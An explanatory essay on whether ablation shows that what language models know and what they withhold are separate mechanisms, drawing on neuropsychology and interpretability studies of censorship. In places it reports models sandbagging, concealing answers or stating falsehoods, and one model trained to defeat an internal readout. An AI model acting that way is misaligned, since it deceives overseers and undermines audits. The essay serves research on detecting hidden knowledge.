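# When Ablation Experiments Show That Knowing and Withholding Are Separate Mechanisms in Language Models

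## What it means for a model to know something and withhold it

A large language model can have information and still fail to state it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to 32 politically sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The English answers make it hard to argue that the model had never learned the history.

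Researchers who want to know what produces the refusal can disable a part of the network and see which behaviour changes. They call this ablation. The argument they build on it usually goes like this:

1. The model withholds an answer, and some other measurement shows that it has the information.
2. The researchers ablate a component of the network, C.
3. The withholding vanishes, or nearly so.
4. The information survives, by the same measurement as before or because the model's new answers are correct.
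5. Therefore knowing and withholding are separate mechanisms in the model.

Steps 1 to 4 report observations. Step 5 is an inference, which can be wrong even if every observation is correct. Frank draws a version of this inference. After ablation aimed at political sensitivity produced accurate answers in three of four models, Frank concluded that post-training (the late stage of training that shapes how a model behaves towards users) had mostly added a policy while leaving the models' knowledge in place. Frank calls the two "empirically and causally distinct systems" in the paper's introduction, but is more careful in the discussion, acknowledging that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations.

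Neuropsychologists have reasoned this way for much longer, using strokes and head injuries instead of ablation. When a patient loses one ability but keeps another, they conclude that the two depend on different parts of the mind. They have argued for decades about when that conclusion is justified, and researchers can use most of the resulting tests in language-model experiments.

### The network and the ways of interfering with it

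Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself but carries information from earlier layers to later ones. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

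A layer has two blocks. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering networks from the inside, write the update in two lines, with x as the stream on entry to the layer:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The attention block consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, and its units are called neurons. The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. Its weights are set during training and stay the same from prompt to prompt.

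An experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues recount, shows how feed-forward blocks and attention heads divide the work of recalling a fact. The experimenters scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt until the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then copied activations from an undisturbed run into the scrambled one, one location at a time, to see which of them restored the answer, a technique known as patching. Feed-forward blocks retrieved the fact early, at the tokens that name the subject, and attention heads later carried it to the end of the prompt. Retrieving a fact and delivering it therefore happen at different places even in ordinary recall, so a fault in delivery could stop the model from giving an answer that it still has stored.

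Networks represent more properties than they have neurons by spreading each property over many neurons. Researchers therefore often look for a direction, a line in the space of activations along which a property varies. Frank found a direction for political sensitivity by averaging the activations for 24 sensitive prompts and subtracting the average for 24 matched harmless ones. Researchers also train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. Zhang and colleagues write that "decodability is not causality", meaning that a successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

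Causal claims need an intervention. To ablate a head or a neuron, an experimenter sets its output to zero or to its average value. To ablate a direction v, with v scaled to length one, the experimenter changes each activation h to

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

The product h · v is how far the activation h extends along the line. Setting α to 1 removes exactly that much and leaves the rest of h unchanged, while a larger α moves the activation past zero to the opposite side. Frank tried values from 2 to 20 on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and found that most refusals remained at 2 and none at 8. By the formula, an α of 8 leaves the activation at minus seven times its original extent along the line, which goes well beyond removal.

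Steering means deliberately adding a direction to a model's activations. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, first found a direction that marks which of several answers a model recognises as correct, and then added it at the tokens of a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B then chose that wrong answer about 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. This is fair evidence that the direction influences what the model says, but an ablation that Dingeto ran did not establish that the model needs it.

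### Knowing

Researchers have not settled what it takes for a language model to know something. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes their use of the word as "somewhat haphazard[]". One common test credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", but models give inconsistent completions when the wording changes. It is also unclear how much else a model must get right, such as whether it can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. In the paper's survey, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions.

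An ablation experiment needs only a modest definition of knowing. For this purpose, a model knows something if an experimenter can recover the information from it by some measure other than the answer it is withholding. Without a separate measure, the missing answer would have to serve as evidence about both knowing and withholding.

The easiest way to test whether a model knows something it withheld is to ask again under other conditions. GLM-Z1's English answers are one example. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides another. Its Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the Falun Gong movement, but sometimes answered correctly. The researchers also retrained one of the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics. Over ten attempts per question, the share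 of the relevant facts that the model stated rose from 26% to 73%. Since the retraining contained none of those facts, the model must have had them already. Evidence of this kind shows that the information is somewhere in the network, but not that the computation on the original prompt could reach it. For example, a model that answers correctly in English may not have been able to reach the same facts when asked in Chinese.

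Another way to test whether a model knows a fact is to give it a task it cannot do well without that fact. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to behave as though its user were, say, female and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave it questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depended on the user's gender and could not be guessed from the question. The model did about as well as one without this training that had been told the gender, and it still denied knowing it.

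Experimenters can also measure knowledge by how a model ranks candidate answers, rather than by the answer it gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) takes every pair of one correct and one plausible wrong answer to a question, and defines the model's knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scores can be external, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or internal, computed by a probe on its internal states. Under this definition, what a model knows depends on how answers are scored. On about 1,700 questions on topics such as spouses and book authors, measured knowledge was higher with the internal score than with any external one in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer first even though the model never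 produced it in 1,000 attempts.

### Withholding, and what resembles it

That last result suggests that a model can fail to state something it knows without concealing it. Questions about book authors give a model little reason to hide anything, yet it still did not produce the answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly separates storage from recall. It tests storage by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and asking for the rest, and it finds that recall is the bottleneck.

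Withholding means failing to state something the model knows, by refusing, evading, feigning ignorance or answering wrongly. This definition also covers wrong answers caused by a failure of recall. In practice, researchers can exclude these by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly under some condition, and counting a failure as withholding only if it depends on that condition. Dingeto uses roughly this method. A model counts as knowing the answer to a question if it answers correctly when it is not under pressure to hide the answer, and as concealing the answer if it knows it but still answers wrongly.

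Refusals are the easiest form of withholding to count, but counting them alone can badly mismeasure withholding. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected, for instance by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese but only 2% of those in English. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. Inaccuracy is harder to identify as withholding because it can also come from ignorance.

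A model may lack a fact because it never learned it, or because its developer removed it by unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Dingeto distinguishes removal from concealment by whether a prompt, a password or some other trigger can bring the ability back with the weights unchanged. If one can, the model was concealing the ability. An internal readout was consistent with this distinction. It stayed well above the level for unknown questions when models hid their answers, and fell to about that level after the more thorough unlearning runs. The readout cannot separate erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, because in both cases there is nothing for it to detect. An auditor needs a record of what the model could do before to tell these apart. Removal in this sense is not final, because light retraining can restore some of the lost knowledge.

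### Single and double dissociation

A car with a weak battery may fail to start while its dashboard still lights up. The starter and the lights draw on the same battery, but the starter needs far more current. This is a single dissociation, in which one fault impairs one function and spares another. It does not show that the starter and the lights have separate power supplies.

Suppose a second car starts at once but has a dark dashboard because the fuse for the lights has blown. Together, the two cars show a double dissociation, in which one fault impairs starting but not the lights, and another impairs the lights but not starting. A weak battery cannot explain the second car. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, but the textbook example dates from the nineteenth century. Paul Broca described patients who could no longer speak but still understood speech, and Carl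 Wernicke described patients who produced fluent, jumbled speech and no longer understood it.

The five-step argument rests on a single dissociation, in which ablating C impairs withholding but spares knowing, so the ablated model answers more questions than the intact one. A double dissociation would also need a second intervention that removes the information but leaves the refusals in place, so that a model with no facts about Tiananmen still declined to discuss it. Strictly speaking, such a model isn't withholding anything, because it doesn't have the information. An experimenter looking for this reverse pattern therefore has to score refusals and evasions as behaviour, whether or not the model knows the answer.

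### Where the distinction matters in practice

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and those tests assume that the model is trying. A model may instead underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To detect this, auditors need evidence of what the model knows that does not depend on its test score. Checks on unlearning have the same problem, since a model that has only stopped talking about a hazardous subject can look like one that has forgotten it. In an example from Dingeto, a model withheld its answers after circuit-breaking, a safety method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The readout still recovered the right option with an accuracy of 0.90, where guessing would score 0.25.

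Monitors that read a model's internal states also depend on the distinction between knowing and withholding. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and used them to detect false statements about Chinese politics. On the smaller of two Qwen3 models, the probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers, and on the larger one they did worse. This is encouraging for monitoring, provided the signal for what a model knows doesn't change when the model starts disclosing more or less of it.

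If knowing and withholding share mechanisms, an ablation that stops a refusal may also damage the model's knowledge, and an auditor would then mistake a model that was hiding an answer for one that never had it. Training can also weaken the internal signal that a readout relies on without removing the knowledge. Dingeto trained one model to sandbag and to flatten this signal at the same time. The readout fell to its level for questions the model had never known, although the model still scored 0.71 when its trigger was present.

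## Deciding what "separate mechanisms" claims

The claim that knowing and withholding are separate mechanisms can mean at least four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it means | What it predicts under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Different directions | The model represents what it knows and whether to withhold it along different lines in its activations | If the lines are at right angles, removing one leaves the reading along the other unchanged at that point in the network. Nothing follows for later layers or for behaviour |
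| Independent variation | Each can change while the other stays as it was | Some intervention changes withholding alone and some other intervention changes knowing alone, though both may act on the same components |
| Distinct components | Each needs at least one component that the other does not need | Disabling one component stops withholding and spares knowing. Disabling another removes the knowledge and leaves the refusals |
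| Separate systems | The two have no components in common | No single component exists whose loss impairs both |

An experiment can establish one of these and leave the next one open. Suppose that r and v are directions at right angles and that v has length one. Removing v from an activation x then makes no difference to how far x extends along r:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x

That guarantee holds only at the place where the researcher removes v. The next layer computes from the altered activation and may write less along r as a result. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested for this using two directions that both influence refusal, which they had forced to be at right angles. On 128 harmful instructions, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational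 independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the angle between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer. They found directions in Google's Gemma 2 2B that came close to meeting it, but they had to build the standard into the search.

A right angle between two directions is no better as evidence when researchers only read the activations and don't intervene. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) includes a proof that the angle between two directions gives no information about whether the readings along them are statistically independent. The proof uses activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius one. If the reading along one direction is close to 1, the reading along any perpendicular direction must be close to 0, so the two readings depend on each other.

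Frank reports a possible case in Qwen3-8B, where the directions for political sensitivity and for safety refusals are almost perpendicular, yet ablating the safety direction removed political censorship. The paper's own tally makes the removal less clear, since 35% of the 48 responses after that ablation were still refusals and another 23% were evasions.

Independent variation doesn't imply distinct components either. Consider a basin with a hot tap and a cold tap that run into one spout. A person can change the temperature without changing the flow, by opening one tap while closing the other, and can change the flow without changing the temperature by opening both in proportion. Yet temperature and flow both depend on both taps, and if a plumber shuts off the hot supply, both of them drop. GLM-Z1's habit of answering in English and refusing in Chinese is similar evidence. It suggests that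 withholding can vary while knowledge stays put, which is half of independent variation, and it gives no information about components. (State-trace analysis, a later topic, counts how many quantities vary, which is also a different matter from how many systems there are.)

Any two abilities in a transformer are almost certainly not separate systems in the literal sense, because they share the residual stream and the final step that turns it into words. Anyone who claims they are separate has to say which part of the network the claim covers. Frank's phrase "distinct systems" sounds like this strong claim, but the same paper describes routing, the learned process that turns a detected topic into a behaviour, as "a functional abstraction inferred from intervention effects". By the paper's definition, researchers may infer routing whenever an intervention changes behaviour and leaves detection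 intact. This requires only a single dissociation, which is far from enough to show that the systems are separate.

Frank (2026) is more exact in a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes*. Frank points out that Zhao and colleagues had already separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. That result belongs in the table's first row. Frank then asks which components turn one representation into the other, and the proposed answer includes a single attention head that helps trigger the refusal.

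### Teuber's two questions

Teuber faced a similar ambiguity in the 1955 article that introduced double dissociation. He started from the observation that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies separates two questions that Teuber asked about this finding. The localisation question is whether visual discrimination depends only on the temporal lobes. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes serve only visual discrimination.

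Both questions apply to ablation. If disabling component C stops a model from withholding, the localisation question is whether disabling other components would have the same effect, which researchers test by ablating them. The dedication question is what else C does, which they test by measuring the model's other abilities with C disabled. A study needs both kinds of test to answer both questions.

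Teuber took the difficulty seriously because of Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats that had learned to tell bright from dark lost the habit if Lashley destroyed one visual area, and kept it if he destroyed any other part of the cortex. Rats that had learned a maze lost that habit if he destroyed the same visual area or any other area of equal size. Damage to the visual area therefore impaired both habits, the first because of where the damage was and the second because of how much there was. Lashley also compared mazes. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a rat's performance in a complex maze, while performance in a simpler one survived the loss of as much as 50%. A researcher who saw only a rat with 30% damage would find one maze habit impaired and the other intact, and might conclude that they had separate locations, when in fact they had the same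 location and one maze was harder.

This is why Teuber did not accept a single dissociation. If temporal damage impairs discrimination by sight and spares discrimination by touch, sight may just be more vulnerable to damage there. He wanted a second patient, with a lesion elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight. The first patient's trouble with sight indicates that sight depends on the temporal lobes, and the second patient's intact sight indicates that it doesn't depend on the other area. The second patient's trouble with touch makes it implausible that touch survived in the first patient merely because it is the more robust ability. Teuber said that "conclusive proof" required this combined pattern. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that even this pattern is logically insufficient.

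### A dissociation that changed a theory

In the 1960s the dominant theory of memory was a chain. Information entered a short-term store, and long-term memory received it from there.

The patient known as HM had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery. He could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact. This dissociation was consistent with the theory that long-term memory requires everything short-term memory requires and something more, because HM could have lost only the additional part.

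The chain did rule out the opposite case, a patient with poor short-term memory who still learned normally. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington told her colleague Tim Shallice that she might have found one, he called it "theoretically impossible". The patient, KF, was a 28-year-old man who had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. Warrington and Shallice reported in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (1969) that he could reliably repeat only one spoken digit. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.72 for healthy people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten words in seven trials, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and still remembered seven of the words two months later.

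Warrington and Shallice tested two other explanations before attributing KF's difficulty to memory. He might have misheard the digits, so they read out lists at one item per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular number. He detected all 20. He might also have had trouble speaking, so they let him point to printed digits instead, but he did no better with strings of three or four. He recalled more when the digits were presented in print, getting 48 of 60 right from printed strings of three and 37 of 60 from spoken ones.

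KF's case moved psychologists towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store behind digit span. But his better score with printed digits limits this conclusion. His impaired store was the one for spoken material, and Warrington and Shallice suggested that a separate visual store helped him with print. His results count only against the chain that his tests measured, so long-term memory could still depend on some other short-term store.

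HM and KF both showed clear dissociations, but only KF's was a problem for the theory, because the theory had ruled out his pattern in advance.

### Withholding as a chain

A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen but freely discusses the Kent State shootings must have some way of detecting what to withhold. The natural hypothesis is again a chain, in which the model detects sensitive content, decides how to respond, and writes an answer or a refusal. Frank's framework of detection, routing and output has the same three stages.

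Where knowledge of the facts fits into this chain depends on whether the detector responds to the question or to the answer. If it responds to the question, identifying the topic as Tiananmen takes some knowledge, but not the date of the killings or the name of anyone involved. If it responds to the answer, the model first retrieves the facts internally, and they are then detected as forbidden and suppressed. Ablation can give different results in these two cases.

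| Result of an ablation | Detector reads the question | Detector reads the retrieved answer |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding stops and the facts survive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Withholding stops and the facts disappear too | Allowed | Allowed |
| The facts disappear and the model still refuses the same questions | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Detection disappears and the model still refuses the same questions and answers the rest | Ruled out | Ruled out |

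The five-step argument relies on the result at the top of the table, HM's pattern, which both chains allow. If the detector's input is the retrieved answer, withholding depends on everything that knowing depends on, plus a decision, so an ablation that stops the decision will spare the knowledge. Knowing has no component of its own in this case, so the claim of distinct components is false even though the experiment gave the result its supporters hoped for. If the detector's input is the question, that claim is true, because only knowing needs the fact-retrieval machinery and only withholding needs the decision. The claim of separate systems would still be false, since both abilities depend on the model having understood the question.

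Researchers could distinguish the two chains by finding that the facts disappear and the refusals stay, but they seldom look for this reverse pattern. Timing alone does not distinguish them. In the follow-up paper, Frank found that a signal favouring refusal is already present in Qwen3-8B while the model is processing the prompt. That signal could come from a detector that reads the question, or from one that reads retrieved facts, since the Space Needle experiment showed that models also retrieve facts while processing the prompt.

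Evidence against both chains would have to look like KF, in which a model can no longer distinguish sensitive questions from harmless ones but still refuses only the sensitive ones. A model that refused everything would not qualify, because its decision step could be stuck. A model in which one probe had stopped working would not qualify either, because the information might survive somewhere the probe doesn't read. A convincing case would probably mean that the model had a second route to refusal, which is plausible because Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that influence refusal more or less independently of one another.

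Frank treats 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B as clean evidence for the staged picture. The model never refused a political question in English, although probes picked out the political content, so it seems to have the detection stage without the decision stage. Both chains allow this result. The evidence that Yi detects political content is also weaker than it looks. Frank shows that a probe can reach 100% accuracy on its own training prompts even with randomly shuffled labels, and that the informative test is to hold out a whole topic. The paper reports that test for eight models, but not for Yi.

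### Inference to the best explanation

Finding the reverse pattern would still not prove that the mechanisms are separate. Davies describes a common belief that neuropsychologists follow a special rule that lets them deduce from any double dissociation that the mind has a separate module for each task. He rejects the rule and doubts that many neuropsychologists ever held it. No science deduces its explanatory theories from its data, because a theory that explains the data has to go beyond them. Davies notes that critics publish papers asking what double dissociations prove, though nobody publishes papers asking the same about data in general.

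Artificial networks provide a direct counterexample to the rule. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single-route network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs survived and irregular ones were badly impaired. One copy showed the reverse. Together these results form a double dissociation, even though the network had no separate modules for the two kinds of verb.

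The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure as an abstract principle, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. Davies would agree with most of this but draws a more hopeful lesson. In his view, neuropsychologists infer the best explanation of a dissociation, as other scientists do with their evidence, and a dissociation can shift the balance between theories without settling the matter. Let T₁ be the theory that one system does both tasks, T₂ the theory that there are two, and D a double dissociation. By Bayes' theorem:

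Pr(T₂ | D) / Pr(T₁ | D) = [Pr(D | T₂) / Pr(D | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much the evidence changes the odds, and the second is the odds before that evidence. In Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment, the chance that two randomly damaged copies would form a double dissociation was about 1.3 in a million. If a two-route network produced one more often than that, a double dissociation would favour two routes, perhaps strongly. T₁ could still be more probable if other evidence had favoured it by enough.

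Davies also calculates how much the location of the damage adds to the evidence, using an imaginary brain with two locations and invented probabilities. If there is only one system, a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001 wherever the damage falls. If there are two systems, they are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to occupy one location each. If they are spread out, the probability is again 0.001. If they occupy one location each, it is 0.1 when the two patients have damage in different places and zero when they have it in the same place. Without knowing where the damage is, a double dissociation is 25.5 times as probable with two systems as with one. Knowing that the patients have damage in different places raises the figure to 50.5.

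This depends on both patients having their systems in the same places, which neuropsychologists have to assume. Researchers can avoid the assumption by performing both ablations on the same language model. If they take the two halves of a double dissociation from different models, they still need it, and it looks unsafe, at least for directions, because Frank found almost no overlap between the political directions of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B.

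Language-model researchers also have a disadvantage, because they can try hundreds of ablations and report the one with the cleanest result, whereas patients arrive with whatever damage they have. Frank's sweep of Qwen3-8B covered 180 combinations of layer, strength and direction, and the model has 1,152 attention heads. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that at least one ablation in the search would produce the pattern if there were only one system. Anyone who looked through all 13,720 of Plunkett and Bandelow's copies would have been certain to find a double dissociation.

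Davies borrows from the philosopher Peter Lipton the idea that this kind of inference has two stages, drawing up a shortlist of explanations and then choosing from it. When the shortlist has one entry, the choice is a formality. Suppose an ablation stops a model from withholding and appears to leave its knowledge intact. Besides distinct components, the shortlist should include at least these:

- Knowing and withholding draw on one shared resource and withholding needs more of it, so moderate damage stops withholding first. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact.
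- Withholding depends on everything that knowing depends on, plus a further step, and the ablation disabled the further step.
- The two rely on overlapping systems. Each may have some components of its own, but the claim of separate systems is false.
- Both use the same components in different proportions. Partial damage to different components can then produce even a double dissociation.
- The ablation hit one region of a continuous space that has no parts. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. Each sees where the other can't, and nobody concludes that they have lost different visual systems.
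- Any disturbance of that size would have stopped the refusals, as any large enough lesion disrupted Lashley's rats in the complex maze.
- The researcher tried many ablations and found this pattern by chance.
- The ablation added something. Neuropsychologists assume that damage only takes away from the system, but an ablation strong enough to reverse an activation may push the model towards answering.
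- The test of knowing was too easy to register the damage, or it tested whether the model recognises the topic when the question was whether it still has the facts.

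## Measuring knowledge and withholding independently

The five-step argument needs separate measurements of what a model knows and how often it withholds what it knows. A count of refusals provides neither, because it combines refusals of questions the model could answer with refusals of questions it couldn't.

### Why refusal counts are not enough

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions in a test. It refuses the questions it knows at a rate w₁ and the ones it doesn't know at a rate w₂. When it attempts a question it doesn't know, it guesses right at a rate g. If the model withholds only by refusing, it gets every question right that it both knows and attempts, and:

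P(refuse) = k·w₁ + (1 − k)·w₂

P(correct) = k(1 − w₁) + (1 − k)(1 − w₂)g

Only w₁ measures withholding, because a model can't withhold an answer it doesn't have. The table applies the formulas to an invented test with four options per question, so g is 0.25.

| | k | w₁ | w₂ | Refusals | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| After ablation, knowledge intact | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
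| After ablation, knowledge damaged | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 43% | 47% |

The damaged model has lost five-eighths of what it knew, yet its refusal rate is within two percentage points of the undamaged model's. An experimenter would need about 3,800 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Even with that many questions, the experimenter could not work out how much the model knows from its refusal rate alone, because many combinations of k, w₁ and w₂ produce the same rate. For example, a model that knows little and hides little of it (k = 0.2, w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.9) also refuses 76% of the questions.

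Correct answers are more informative, but an increase in them doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge. In the damaged case, they rise from 12% to 43%. A paper could truthfully report that the ablation nearly eliminated refusals and more than tripled correct answers, even though it also destroyed most of the model's knowledge.

An experimenter who has both rates can work out how much the model could know. The share of questions that the model both knows and answers, a, is:

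a = [P(correct) − g(1 − P(refuse))] / (1 − g)

The model knows at least this share of the questions, and it may also know any of the ones it refused. So k lies between a and a + P(refuse), a range as wide as the refusal rate. In the example, k is between 0.08 and 0.84 before the ablation. Afterwards, it is between 0.72 and 0.84 if knowledge is intact, and between 0.27 and 0.37 if knowledge is damaged.

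An experimenter who found 12% refusals and 76% correct answers after the ablation could conclude that most of the knowledge had survived, because the loss can't be more than 12 points. If the figures were 10% and 43%, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the ablation had done any damage, since the model might have known only 30% of the answers to begin with. To find out, the experimenter would need to measure what the model knew before the ablation, when it was refusing most of the questions.

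The formulas also assume that the model never withholds knowledge by answering wrongly, but the Qwen3 models did so when they made false statements about Falun Gong. If a model does this, a wrong answer no longer indicates ignorance. Scores well below chance can reveal this behavior, because a model that doesn't know the answers gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. To do reliably worse, a model has to identify the right option and avoid it.

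Models also often favour a particular position in the list of options, which further complicates the problem of guessing. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options. With four options, a model that guesses at random passes one question in 256, and a model that always picks the second option never passes. However, this test puts questions the model partly knows in the unknown group.

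### Ways to measure what a model knows

Researchers have four main ways of measuring knowledge without relying on the withheld answer.

| Measure | What a success shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answers under another prompt, password or language | The network has the information, and some input brings it out | The original prompt may not give access to the same facts. A failure may mean that the model withholds there too |
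| A task that requires the fact | The model can use the fact without stating it | Other cues in the task may give the answer away |
| Recognising the right option | The model can tell the right answer from wrong ones | Recognition is easier than recall, and the wording of the options can give the answer away |
| A probe | The activations carry the information | The probe may fit noise, or may detect what the model is about to say |

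A model's answers under another condition are easiest to interpret when researchers created that condition themselves. For example, they can train a model to answer questions on a subject only when the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to find out which questions the model can answer, and check any other measure of knowledge against that list. Answers in another language are harder to interpret, since GLM-Z1 may have learned different things about Tiananmen from English text than from Chinese text.

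Recognizing an answer is usually easier than recalling it. A student who can't recall the capital of Kazakhstan may still pick it out of a list of four. Ablation can likewise ruin a model's recall while hardly affecting its score on a multiple-choice test. An experimenter who counts refusals on open questions but tests knowledge with multiple choice is therefore more likely to find that knowledge survived. It is safer to use the same questions in the same format before and after the ablation, and to include some that test recall.

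### Why a probe can fit any labels

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and predicts a label from it. To fit n examples perfectly, it needs weights w that satisfy n equations, one for each activation xᵢ and its label yᵢ:

w · xᵢ = yᵢ

The probe has d adjustable weights, one for each dimension of the activation. If d is at least n, the number of activations, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the probe can fit any set of labels perfectly, even labels assigned by coin toss.

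The same thing happens with dots on paper. If three dots don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate them by colour however they are coloured. (A probe with an added constant, like a line that need not pass through the origin, can fit any labelling of one more example than it has dimensions.) No straight line can separate four dots at the corners of a square if each pair of opposite corners has its own colour. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often train probes on a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, which is why Frank's political probes could fit shuffled labels. More examples help, but Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that even with twice as many examples as dimensions, a linear classifier can separate half of all possible labellings.

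Accuracy on the training examples is therefore worthless as evidence when the examples are few. The basic remedy is to test the probe on new questions, preferably from new topics, since it might otherwise rely on vocabulary that the training and test questions share. Dingeto retracted a result for this reason. In an earlier report, a fixed direction still found the right answers with an accuracy of 0.681 in a model trained to defeat the readout. When Dingeto separated the fitting questions from the test questions, accuracy fell to 0.367, about the level for questions the model didn't know.

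A second danger is trying many layers and reporting the best one. To account for this, Dingeto shuffles the labels, repeats the analysis at every layer, and keeps the highest score. Doing this many times shows how well the best layer scores by chance, and the real result has to exceed those scores.

Even a probe that works on new questions may be measuring the wrong thing. When a model lies about a question with two options, the right answer is always the one it doesn't give, so a probe can find it by detecting the model's output and choosing the other option. One such probe scored 0.985, but its score fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on trials where the model answered honestly and tested it on trials where the model concealed the answer. Using four options also makes this shortcut less useful, since ruling out the model's choice still leaves three.

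### The Probe of Internal Recognition

Dingeto's own readout, the Probe of Internal Recognition, adapts the Concealed Information Test, a forensic technique in which investigators show a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys. Someone who recognises the true detail tends to react more strongly to it, whatever they say. The probe applies this to a multiple-choice question, using the wrong options as decoys and the model's activations in place of the suspect's reactions.

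For each question q, let x(q, j) be the activation at the last token of option j, and let c be the correct option. Using a set K of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto computes a recognition direction:

w = average over q in K of [x(q, c) − average of x(q, j) over the wrong options j]

Subtracting the wrong options removes whatever all the options have in common, such as the subject of the question. What remains, after averaging over many questions, is mostly what distinguishes a right option from a wrong one. For a new question, each option gets a score:

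r(j) = x(q, j) · w

The option that the probe scores highest is its prediction of the one the model recognises. Fitting the probe takes little data. On Gemma 2 9B, ten known questions were enough to find the concealed answer 82% of the time. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weak in the early layers and near the output.

Dingeto told eight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi) to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The probe identified the right answer with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40. These figures are a better baseline than the 0.25 expected from guessing, because they include any help the probe gets from the wording of the options or from partial knowledge. The probe's accuracy exceeded this baseline by at least 0.40 in every model.

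An experimenter could use these two accuracies to estimate k while a model is still refusing. If the probe is right on a share r₁ of known questions and r₀ of unknown ones, its overall accuracy A is k·r₁ + (1 − k)·r₀, and so:

k = (A − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

With r₁ at 0.85 and r₀ at 0.30, the model in the invented example would have an overall accuracy of 74% if its knowledge were intact and 47% if it were damaged. That gap is much larger than the one between refusal rates of 12% and 10%. The probe is worse at identifying which individual questions the model knows. In the damaged model, only 55% of the questions the probe got right would be ones the model knew.

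The calculation assumes that the ablation does not change r₁ and r₀, which an experimenter would have to check. Gemma 3 shows how easily they can change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A few of its dimensions have values large enough to swamp the rest, and the probe found the right answer only 39% of the time. After Dingeto put all dimensions on the same scale, accuracy rose to 74%, though the model's knowledge had not changed. An ablation that made a few dimensions very large or very small could lower a probe's accuracy in the same way.

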